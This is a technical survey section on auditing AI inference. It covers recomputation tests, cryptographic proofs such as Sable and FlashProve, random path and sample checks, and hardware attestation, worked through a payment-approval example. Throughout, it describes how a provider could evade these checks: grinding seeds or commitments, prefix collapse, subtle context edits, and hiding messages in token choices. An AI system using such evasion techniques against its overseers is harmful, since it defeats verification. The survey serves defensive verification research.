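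In EigenAI, the provider puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. For a fixed period anyone can challenge the answer, and a group of verifiers then repeats the computation inside secure hardware. Unless at least two thirds of the votes confirm the answer, the provider loses its deposit. If a provider gains G by cheating, has a deposit of S and faces a challenge with probability p, cheating has a negative expected return when

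(1 − p)G − pS < 0.

For a gain of €48,000 and a deposit of €480,000, this requires a challenge in more than 9.1% of cases, assuming every challenge exposes the fraud.

The client's signed request can include the Merkle root of any documents or tool outputs the prompt refers to. The payment company could use the root to tie the request to one version each of the policy page and the memory note.

Hawkeye reproduces the GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor without changing the provider's routines. Badash and colleagues first had to work out the order in which each GPU adds its products. They gave some products large values that cancelled out and the rest tiny values. If the tiny values remained in the sum, the GPU must have added the large ones separately. Using the order and rounding rules from these tests, their program's results for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices matched those of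 three generations of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit. The auditor has to know which GPU the provider used and, to reproduce a whole model, the order of operations that the provider's software chose.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) exactly reproduces whole model runs, including runs from other NVIDIA GPUs, without the settings that make computation deterministic but slow. This works if the auditor has the right information about the run and the software avoids certain operations whose order the GPU doesn't fix. Cankaya argues for exact matching because a provider that knows the auditor's tolerance can exploit it, for instance by hiding messages in its choice of tokens.

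A provider may not want to do this for all its traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) limits it to selected requests. For these, the server generates tokens in the normal way, checks them with a deterministic computation and rolls back if they differ. The payment company could request this for approvals but not for ordinary questions.

### Allowing for rounding

An auditor who can't reproduce the provider's run exactly has to decide which differences are small enough to be rounding error. TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025) uses fingerprints of the model's internal numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes (Wang, Li and colleagues, *VeriLLM*, 2025). The auditor runs the model on the same text and checks that the resulting numbers are close to the provider's.

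TOPLOC doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A dishonest provider could change "hold" to "approve" in the payment answer, run the model over the altered text and record the fingerprints from that run. Those fingerprints would be correct for the altered text. Karvonen and colleagues also write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too loose to detect small changes, such as weights stored at lower precision.

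Their main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice itself. Many servers add random noise to the logits and pick the token with the highest value of

logit + T × noise.

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. A number called the seed determines the noise, so an auditor with the same seed can produce the same noise. The auditor feeds the logged answer into the model and computes a score at each position:

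score = value of the auditor's top token − value of the logged token

If the logged token matches the auditor's token, the score is zero. If the auditor's run gave "hold" a value of 12.4 and "approve" 9.1, a logged "approve" would score 3.3, the difference between the two. The auditor caps very large scores so that one odd token can't dominate. Because the auditor always continues from the logged tokens, an early disagreement doesn't carry over to later tokens.

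Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as a statistical test between two hypotheses:

- H₀: the provider used the agreed weights, number formats, temperature and seed, and only rounding separates the two runs.
- H₁: the provider deviated from this specification in some way.

The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and rejects H₀ if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor first collects scores from honest runs on trusted machines.

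Honest runs rarely produce large scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary scores were as high as 3.3. But about four in 10,000 honest tokens got the maximum score, because the auditor's run had excluded them as too unlikely. A single altered word would therefore look suspicious but wouldn't prove tampering.

The main experiments covered three models and 2,000 prompts, with hundreds of thousands of tokens for each setting. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a deviating provider has a higher average score than one from an honest provider. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

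| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights at 4 bits | KV cache at 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

With false alarms limited to at most 1% of honest batches, the auditor needs about 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights almost every time, and about 10,000 to detect the 8-bit cache. The higher temperature goes undetected even with 10,000 tokens, partly because the honest runs came from several hardware setups, which widened the range of normal scores. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the higher temperature too.

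The team also simulated a bug that made the software ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and choose at random from the top few. The plain average of the scores missed one version of this bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but an average of only the most extreme scores detected it with 10,000 tokens.

These results concern deviations that affect all of a provider's traffic. If each of the payment agent's answers is 40 tokens long, 1,000 tokens is 25 answers. An auditor could soon tell that the provider was running a cheaper version of the model, but might never notice one altered approval among thousands of unaltered ones.

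Without the seed, the auditor can still measure how improbable the logged tokens are on average. But a provider running 4-bit weights can defeat this simpler test by lowering the temperature until the average looks normal. Token-DiFR still detected the change in an experiment that used this tactic.

The auditor needs far fewer tokens if the provider sends a few extra bytes. Activation-DiFR, a second method from the same team, compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and an 8-bit cache from about 16. It has the same gap as TOPLOC, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with the token test when the stakes are high.

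### Why checking can be faster than generating

A model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The auditor already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in one parallel pass, as the model does with a prompt. In VeriLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,278 milliseconds to answer a 512-token prompt with 128 tokens, and the check took 33 milliseconds, or 2.6% as long.

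Wang and colleagues claim an overhead of about 1%, which doesn't follow from this measurement. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, and would give 80% here. The check can also run on several machines at once, each with some of the model's layers, so its duration may understate the computation involved. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that parallel processing handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, which is probably a better guide to how much computation the check needs.

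Agents benefit less, because most of their context comes from a cache. If the payment agent has a context of 4,000 tokens and 3,900 of them are cached, the server only has to process 100 tokens and generate 40. An auditor who doesn't trust the cache has to process all 4,040. Even if processing a token is five times as fast as generating one, this takes as long as generating about 800 tokens. The auditor can reduce the work by checking a whole session in one pass, since the prompts in a session overlap.

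The parallel pass also rounds differently, so it suits a test with a tolerance better than an exact comparison. EigenAI's verifiers repeat the generation instead.

Auditors also need to be checked, because most answers are produced honestly and a paid verifier can save effort by approving everything. VeriLLM requires verifiers to commit to the intermediate values from their own computation before they learn which ones the system will compare, so a verifier who skipped the computation would have nothing valid to show.

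### Would the check notice a different context?

The auditor runs the model on the logged context. If the real context was different, the auditor can detect this only through its effect on the probabilities of the logged tokens.

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the model received the memory note about the phone call, but the log leaves it out. An auditor who suspects this can run the model with and without the note and compute, for each token of the answer,

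evidence = ln P(token, with the note) − ln P(token, without it).

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the note provides 0.01 nats per token on average, odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the missing note require ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or about 460 tokens. A 40-token approval provides only 0.4 nats, or odds of about 3 to 2.

Even 460 tokens would often be too few. If the shifts are small and roughly independent, their total after 460 tokens has a standard deviation of about 3 nats and would favour the wrong context in about 6% of cases. The conclusion also depends on how common such gaps are. If one log in 1,000 has one, evidence favouring a gap by 100 to 1 still leaves odds of 10 to 1 against it.

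However, some words provide much more evidence than others. If the answer mentions a phone call on 3 March and nothing else in the log gives that date, the model would have been very unlikely to write it. If all 365 dates are treated as equally likely, the date alone contributes ln 365 = 5.9 nats, more than the 460 tokens together. The decision can also be informative. If the model approves with a probability of 95% when it has the note and 5% when it doesn't, the word "approve" favors the note having been present by 19 to 1. With the seed, the auditor can also compute which word the logged context would have produced.

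The test works best when the model used something the log omits, especially when it quoted the missing text. It works badly when the log lists something the model never received and the answer would have been the same anyway. If the harness had cut off the policy page but the model approved the payment because of the phone call, the answer would fit the full log almost as well as the real context. Recomputation would then confirm that the answer was plausible, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had read the policy.

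There is little direct evidence on how often the test would catch a changed context, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't run a controlled experiment on it. Their results with a wrong seed suggest caution, since between 76% and 85% of tokens still matched. This happens because the preceding text usually leaves only a few likely next tokens. A small change to the context might alter even fewer tokens than the wrong seed did.

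Karvonen and colleagues came closest to testing context in a survey of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Three of the services had higher scores than the other two, and two of those three used an older conversation format and system prompt. The researchers think this explains much of the difference for those two, but they did not separate it from other causes. The survey makes it plausible that a changed system prompt can raise the score over half a million tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether altering one note would raise the score for a single answer.

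An attacker can also choose changes that are hard to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes attacks that swap a name, reverse a negation or subtly change a policy, using the replacement words that disturb the model's internal state least. According to the paper, such edits need not change the top logits much. If the provider made the same edit in every call, evidence would build up over many answers, and at 0.01 nats per token the auditor would need about a dozen approvals. An edit made in only one call may never produce enough evidence.

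### What the auditor needs

To run these tests, the auditor needs the model's weights, the exact text and usually the seed.

Most leading providers keep their models' weights secret, which is the largest obstacle to recomputing an output. A provider can recompute its own outputs, but an outsider can do so only for models with published weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the provider commit to the numbers that pass between groups of layers. The client later picks some of the groups, and secure hardware on the provider's premises recomputes them, with a tolerance for rounding, so the weights stay with the provider. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider instead gives a cryptographic proof of how far its answers deviate from the claimed model's. The auditor can check this proof without the weights.

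The logged text has to include everything the model received, in the right order, including the hidden system message and the reasoning from earlier turns. The payment company has that reasoning only as encrypted blocks, and a readable summary can't replace it because the model would compute different probabilities from the summary. Confidential documents have to be included too, so the auditor must either be allowed to see them or work inside secure hardware.

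Recomputation relies on the log being complete and accurate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that an attacker can evade recomputation by keeping outputs out of the log or recording them incorrectly.

The client should choose the seed before the call. A provider that chose it afterwards could try one seed after another until the logged context produced the answer it wanted. If "approve" had a probability of 5%, this would take about 20 attempts. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the auditor doesn't need a seed. But if the auditor checked only temperature-zero requests, a provider could behave honestly on those and not on others.

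Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The auditor then has to know which proposals the large model accepted. Karvonen and colleagues outline a test for this but haven't tried it.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold must be loose enough to pass honest providers but strict enough to catch real deviations. Karvonen and colleagues faced this tradeoff when a second software package, running the same Qwen model, produced some differences as large as those from an 8-bit cache. They excluded that package from their main set of honest runs because including it would have made an 8-bit cache look acceptable. Anyone writing an audit contract would have to decide in advance which programs and number formats count as honest.

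The choice is harder still when the auditor has no access to the weights and can only query the provider's model again. Alimoğlu (2026) tests this case in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, using a Claude model that answers quiz questions. The auditor repeats the question and uses an embedding model to measure how far the new answers are in meaning from the logged one. A distance of up to 0.608 passes.

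In one test, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when the logged answer was a confident falsehood about the right question, the threshold accepted it in 27 of 29 trials, even with five reruns. One false answer, which reversed the order of two Civil War battles, had a distance of only 0.115 because it was about the same subject. A reversed payment decision could plausibly pass too.

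More reruns didn't help, because they only measured the same small distance more precisely. Alimoğlu therefore also tried a threshold that depends on how much the reruns differ from one another:

median distance to the logged answer ≤ μ + σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the reruns. With five reruns, this rule caught 19 of the 29 falsehoods and accepted all 15 honest answers. With three, it wrongly rejected three of the honest answers, because three reruns give a poor estimate of σ. In 11 of 15 trials, the rule caught an attacker who knew it and had prepared for it. All of these samples are small, so the rates are rough estimates.

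Unlogged context accidentally spoiled a comparison in the same study. In an early run, the software picked up extra settings from the machine it ran on, and two honest answers to one question ended up 0.95 apart. After Alimoğlu fixed the system prompt, the test rejected 2.2% of honest pairs, down from 15.6%.

### Tools and several models

The payment agent also runs searches, and it might pass its findings to a second model for approval. An auditor who repeated the March search in December would query a changed collection and could get a different policy page. The log must therefore record what each tool returned, and the auditor must use the recorded result in the rerun. Alimoğlu does this with a random number from a website. The rerun shows that the later steps are consistent with the recorded number, but not that the website returned it. Alves and colleagues list tool calls as an open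 problem for EigenAI and plan to add signed logs of them.

When a system chains several models, the auditor can test each step on its own logged input and use hashes to check that the output of one step is the input of the next. Rerunning the whole chain from the first input would let small differences grow at every step. To recompute a step, the auditor needs that step's weights, settings and seed. If one of the models is closed, the auditor can't recompute its step and has to take the output as given.

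Splitting the work also leaves the auditor less evidence for each decision. If the second model only answers "approve" or "hold", the auditor has little more than one token to test. Changing the note that reaches this model could decide whether the payment is approved, and recomputation would find nothing wrong unless the logged context made the answer unlikely.

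## What does a cryptographic proof of the computation add, and what does it cost?

An auditor needs the model's weights to recompute an answer, and a one-word answer gives the auditor very little to test. A cryptographic proof avoids both problems by shifting the extra work to the provider. The provider sends the answer with evidence that the answer follows exactly from committed weights and a committed context, and the auditor can check that evidence without having the weights. Producing the evidence takes far longer than producing the answer.

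### From a model's run to equations

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each request, it then

1. runs the model using whole numbers, so that there is exactly one right result;
2. commits to the trace, which is the record of every number the model computed on the way;
3. expresses each step as an equation that the numbers in the trace must satisfy;
4. proves that all the equations hold, by answering challenges that it could not predict when it committed to the trace.

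Most of the equations concern matrix multiplication. Suppose X holds two tokens with two numbers each, and W holds the weights of a layer:

```
X = | 1  2 |     W = | 2  1 |     Y = XW = | 2  7 |
    | 3  1 |         | 0  3 |              | 6  6 |
```

To check Y without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks random numbers, say r = (5, 4), after the provider has committed to Y, and compares Yr with X(Wr). Both equal (38, 54). If the provider had changed the 7 to an 8, Yr would be (42, 54). A wrong Y passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is extremely unlikely when they come from a large range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while repeating the full multiplication would take 69 billion.

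In this example the verifier can see W. In a real proof, a procedure called sumcheck reduces the equation to a claim about a single value derived from the committed matrices, and the provider opens its commitment to that value. A zero-knowledge proof also adds random masks so the opened values reveal nothing about the weights. The provider usually derives the challenges by hashing its own messages, so the verifier doesn't have to be online.

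Proof systems compute modulo a prime number, which could let a provider pass off a wrong result as correct. Modulo 101, for instance, 60 + 50 wraps around to 9. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2³¹ and proves limits on the size of every number so that none of the equations can wrap around.

Exponentials and square roots don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the provider uses a fixed table of inputs and outputs and proves that each pair in the trace appears in it. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) tested nine language models in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* and found that coarse tables could damage a model's answers more than rounding its weights did. In several large models, most of the damage came from the table for an inverse square root, and making it finer restored nearly all the quality. They also estimate that proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic could take more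 than 1,200 times as long.

### What this adds for a closed model

A verifier needs only the request, the answer, the proof and the commitment to the weights. An outside evaluator could therefore test a model and later confirm that the provider is serving the same one. The provider can also keep part of the context secret, such as its system prompt, and still prove that the computation used the text matching a published commitment. The payment company would learn that the hidden prompt was the same in March and in December, but not what it contained.

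A full proof also protects against a corrupted KV cache. It derives every key and value from the committed context, so the provider could not prove an answer that the corruption had changed. But as with recomputation, caching doesn't reduce the work of proving, because the proof has to cover the whole context.

Not all of these proofs hide the weights. Each proof from Solberg's system, Sable, reveals a little about them, and after about 20,000 proofs an observer could work out a closed model's weights. Sable is meant for models with published weights. An auditor could also check these models by rerunning the computation, but checking a proof for a model with 32 billion parameters takes 19 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require loading the model.

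### Proving a slightly different model

The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, whose answers can differ from those of the version providers normally run. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions. The effect on ability was smaller in two newer Qwen3 models, whose whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU (general knowledge) and within 1.7 points on GSM8K (school mathematics).

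So a provider has to serve the whole-number version from the start, because it can't answer with the ordinary model and reliably prove the answer afterwards with the whole-number one. If the two models agreed at 86.3% of positions, independently at each position, they would agree on all of a 40-token approval in only 0.3% of cases. The real figure would be higher, since a short approval is more predictable than Wikipedia text, but an honest provider would still often be unable to prove its answer.

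### Proving times

Published times are hard to compare because some papers time a whole inference, some a single layer, and others count tokens.

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for proving large language model inference. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. One inference took 388.3 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to check, and the proof was 183 kB.

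*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. Several machines can therefore prove different layers at the same time. On one server processor, the attention part of a layer took 0.9 seconds to prove when each token was represented by 16 numbers, and 184 seconds when it was represented by 256.

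GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. Wang projects that a GPU would need about 68 seconds per layer, or 14 minutes in total, but has not measured this. Running processes in parallel gave a measured speedup of only 2.66 times, because they shared one chip's memory cache.

Solberg's measurements show how the time grows with the context. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, with all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, proving took

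- 92.5 seconds for one text of 4,096 tokens;
- 253 seconds for four such texts together;
- 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens.

The last two cover the same number of tokens, but the single long text takes longer because each token attends to all the earlier ones, so attention work grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of the work. The proof of the 4,096-token text was 135 MiB. Depending on the run, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

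On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The provider must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and each commitment covers about 16 million requests. Per GPU, proving takes about 72 times as long as processing the same text normally, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested.

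Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast. Solberg notes that it reaches this speed with 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at a time, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. By default, each proof checks only one token of output, the most probable one after the given text. Another setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser rule. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as complete. Sable covers every generated token, the random choices and the decision to stop.

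| System | Model and hardware | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, RTX 3090 | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| NanoZK | Test model with 256 numbers per token, one CPU | Attention part of one layer | 184 s | 5.8 kB | 3.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s on average, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |

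The payment agent's context of 4,000 tokens exceeds FlashProve's limit of 1,024. Sable would take about a minute and a half to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation for that context and a 40-token answer. A company could accept that delay before a payment of €48,000, but not before every search the agent makes. There are no current plans to use FlashProve at Anthropic or elsewhere, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

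### Opening random parts of the run

A provider can save nearly all of this work by committing to the whole trace and proving nothing about most of it. In the protocol that Anchuri and colleagues propose, the verifier waits for the commitment and then picks a random path through the network:

1. It starts at one number in the model's output.
2. The provider opens that number, all the numbers in the layer below that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
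3. The verifier recomputes the number from these values and compares the results.
4. It picks one of the numbers from the layer below at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated numbers instead of a path would often miss a substituted model, because the early layers of two models can be very similar. A path always includes the late layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at an input the verifier already knows.

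For Llama-2-7B on the same RTX 3090, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the verifier took 12.44 milliseconds to check a path. The proof contains actual weights and intermediate values, so it isn't zero-knowledge and, at about 3.4 MB, is larger than zkLLM's.

Instead of a cryptographic guarantee, the protocol relies on an assumption called trace separation, that two models with clearly different outputs also compute clearly different intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tested this by feeding values from the base version of Llama-2-7B into the layers of its chat version, using 25 short texts. The mismatch averaged 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last, and it never disappeared. They also tried to forge a matching trace by optimisation. A perfect forgery would have a mismatch of zero, but in about 3.5 million path checks the mismatch never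 fell below 0.373.

These experiments support the assumption for a provider that runs a different model, but they provide much less evidence for one that runs the right model and changes a few numbers. If the provider alters a single number in a layer of width N, checking one path has only a 1/N chance of detecting the change. With N = 4,096, a 99% chance of detection would require about 19,000 paths, or more than 60 GB of proofs at 3.4 MB each. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

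A changed context could escape detection in a similar way. If the provider swapped the 20-token memory note for another text and ran the correct model on the result, every layer would be consistent, and the only mismatch would be between the real note and the input in the trace. If the paths' endpoints were spread evenly across the 4,000 tokens, only one path in 200 would reach the note. The protocol suits an auditor who wants to know whether a provider routinely serves a cheaper model, because it would catch such a provider after a moderate number of requests.

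### FlashProve-Next

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines random samples with zero-knowledge proofs. Its only author, Liang Song, is an independent researcher, and the system does not come from the FlashProve team, despite its name.

The provider publishes model_id, a value that commits it to the deployed weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. The server answers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and records the numbers that pass between steps. Afterwards the provider commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment, the request and the answer selects which steps to check. For each selected step, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, within a set rounding tolerance. Because each check starts from the recorded input, rounding errors don't build up from step to step, and the provider doesn't have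 to serve a whole-number version of the model.

FlashProve-Next covers more of the system's state than the other proofs described here:

- The hidden prompts are part of model_id, so the provider can't change them without publishing a new value.
- The hidden reasoning belongs to the same token sequence as the visible answer, and samples can fall on either.
- The server writes each KV cache entry once, and every later step that uses the entry has to refer to the same committed record. Reused entries stay open to sampling, so a check can reach numbers that came from the wrong adapter.
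- Each turn of a conversation ends with a public anchor that commits to the hidden history.

The anchor for turn i is, in simplified form,

anchorᵢ = H(model_id, session, i, anchorᵢ₋₁, request, answer, hidden history, random string).

The proof for the next turn opens this anchor and shows that the model continued from the same history. Anyone can check that proof, whereas only Anthropic can check its encrypted reasoning blocks. The client has to keep the latest anchor itself to notice that a provider has returned to an older state or split the conversation. If the client includes a random string in each request, the provider can't reuse an old answer with its old proof.

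The system does not verify that what a tool returns is true. Its first version also leaves out text written by other models, such as reasoning summaries and compacted conversations. A commitment also does not show that the weights are good. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a large network whose weights make most of its computation trivial.

### Where the 105 samples come from

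If a fraction f of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss the errors with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. With f = 0.5, ten samples all miss about once in a thousand attempts. That would be enough if the provider had only one attempt, but it can keep changing a random string in its commitment, which gives a new hash and therefore new samples, until all the samples miss the errors.

Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the whole life of the service, and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰:

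2⁶⁴ × (1/2)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰, so k ≥ 104.

Half of the permitted error goes to other parts of the proof, which raises k to 105. The proof uses k samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. The pools are the computation on the input, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of each token. Without separate pools, a provider could hide cheating in a small part of the work. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer is only about 5% of the computation, so the provider could generate the whole answer with a model that needs less compute and still cheat on far less than half of the computation.

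A lower threshold requires more samples, and the proving time grows roughly in proportion:

| Fraction of a pool that must be wrong before the guarantee applies | Samples per pool | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

Alternatively, the client or an auditor can supply a random seed after the provider has committed, which prevents most retries. Song then uses 51 samples per pool (153 in total), with a weaker guarantee of 2⁻²⁰ against 2³⁰ attempts.

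### What the samples can miss

Song writes that at the default threshold a provider could, in every response, skip just under half of the computation in a pool or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. The guarantee does not rule this out, but the provider would be unlikely to pass, because one bad sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of a pool were wrong, the probability that all 105 samples would miss the errors is about 2 in 10³¹.

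Small changes are the more practical danger. Changing "hold" to "approve" in a 40-token answer affects 2.5% of the tokens. The samples would miss it in 7% of attempts, so the provider would succeed after about 14 tries on average, and each try takes little more than a few hashes. With 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning in the same pool, the first attempt would succeed about 90% of the time. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against. A seed from the client would help, since the provider couldn't keep trying until the samples missed the change.

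The provider can also skip most of the work on the earlier context by setting the numbers for those tokens to zero above a certain layer, which Song calls prefix collapse. All the later steps for those tokens are still formally correct, because weights multiplied by zero give zero. To counter this, the system counts a step as bad if anything up to three levels below it is bad, but this reaches only the layers just above where the zeros begin. In an 80-layer model with zeros above the sixth layer, the provider would save 92% of the work on the earlier context, while the system might count only about 4% of the computation as bad.

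If prefix collapse occurred in the payment agent, the policy page would be in the committed context, but most of the model's layers would never have processed it. Nobody has measured how much this would harm the answers. Song treats it as an exotic attack and leaves it out of scope, because tracing every step back to the input would multiply the proving time by roughly the number of layers.

In long contexts, a provider can also ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention, because the effect on the output is smaller than the permitted rounding error. On Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, this could save 33–37% of the computation, even with an extra check that Song added against it. This is an upper limit because it assumes the provider knows in advance which tokens it can ignore.

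### Measured times and unfinished parts

Song's complete proofs cover small models:

| Model and GPU | Samples | Total time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 6000D | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, RTX 6000D | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first run proved a reply with 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and 10 visible ones. Proving took over an hour, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, and the run traced bad steps back only one level instead of three. The second run used a newer version of the prover and took about 100 times as long as generation, but its reply contained no hidden reasoning. The third run used only two samples per pool, so a pool that was half wrong would have passed one time in four.

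Song also reports a time of 1.49 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but this is for only one component. The proof reveals the weights it uses and doesn't connect the computation to the answer the server returned.

In a test on Qwen3-0.6B with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks. The attacks included a shortened context, an altered hidden prompt and a replayed anchor, but not prefix collapse.

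Song wrote 696 definitions and theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They cover the sample counts in the table above, the bound on repeated attempts, the rule for accepting a token and parts of the argument that the proof reveals nothing. Lean has not checked that the software which builds the proofs matches the mathematical description, or that the rounding limits are right. Song also relies on an unproved assumption about the commitment scheme, and there is not yet a complete proof that the newer version of the prover keeps the weights secret. FlashProve has a similar gap, because its paper, Lean proofs and working code are three separate versions, and Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise they match.

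Proving a response takes about 100 times as much computation as generating it, so most services can't prove every response. Song suggests that a provider commit to every response but prove only 1% of them, chosen at random afterwards. A provider that altered a single payment approval would then have a 99% chance of not having to prove that response.

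## Can secure hardware vouch for memory while it is in use?

Hardware that keeps the machine's own operator away from the data slows the system far less than a cryptographic proof would, sometimes by only a few percent. But the company has to trust the chip makers and accept their assumptions about what an attacker can do.

### From the processor to the GPU

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. On current servers it usually contains a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. All three encrypt the protected memory with keys that the other software never receives.

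A client can check from a distance what a TEE is running. This procedure, attestation, has three steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The result is the launch measurement.
2. The client sends a random number, and the processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and the firmware version.
3. The client follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip's maker, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

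The random number stops the provider from replaying an old report. The certificates show that the report came from a genuine chip, because the maker endorses each chip's signing key (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

Language models run mostly on GPUs, which need their own attestation. NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs provide it in a confidential mode. In the design that *PAL*M* (2026) describes, the virtual machine requests a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings, and sends the GPU data only if the report is as expected. The two then encrypt the traffic between them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the integrity of the whole system still depends on the processor's TEE. A client can therefore conclude very little from a genuine GPU report if the processor's report is forged.

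Larger models need several GPUs, and customers can't yet fully verify how these are connected. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines NVIDIA's B300 systems, in which the host manages the switches that connect the GPUs, and several customers may share them. A customer can verify the processor's report, the GPUs' mode and the health of the connections, but not yet which program manages the switches or how it has set the routes between GPUs.

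### Publishing the software

A launch measurement is a hash, so a client can't interpret it without knowing which software it belongs to. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. To let clients identify the software, Apple says it publishes the image of every production version and records its measurement in an append-only public log. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement appears in that log. To run a special version that spies on one customer, Apple would have to list that version where researchers could find it.

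Apple built the service for privacy, and the servers delete each request after answering it. Deletion protects the user's privacy but leaves an auditor with no context to examine later. A payment company would need attested software that also keeps a record.

A report that correctly describes published software can still come from the wrong machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted connections. An attacker could make a client verify a legitimate server but send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp.

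### The cost of confidential mode

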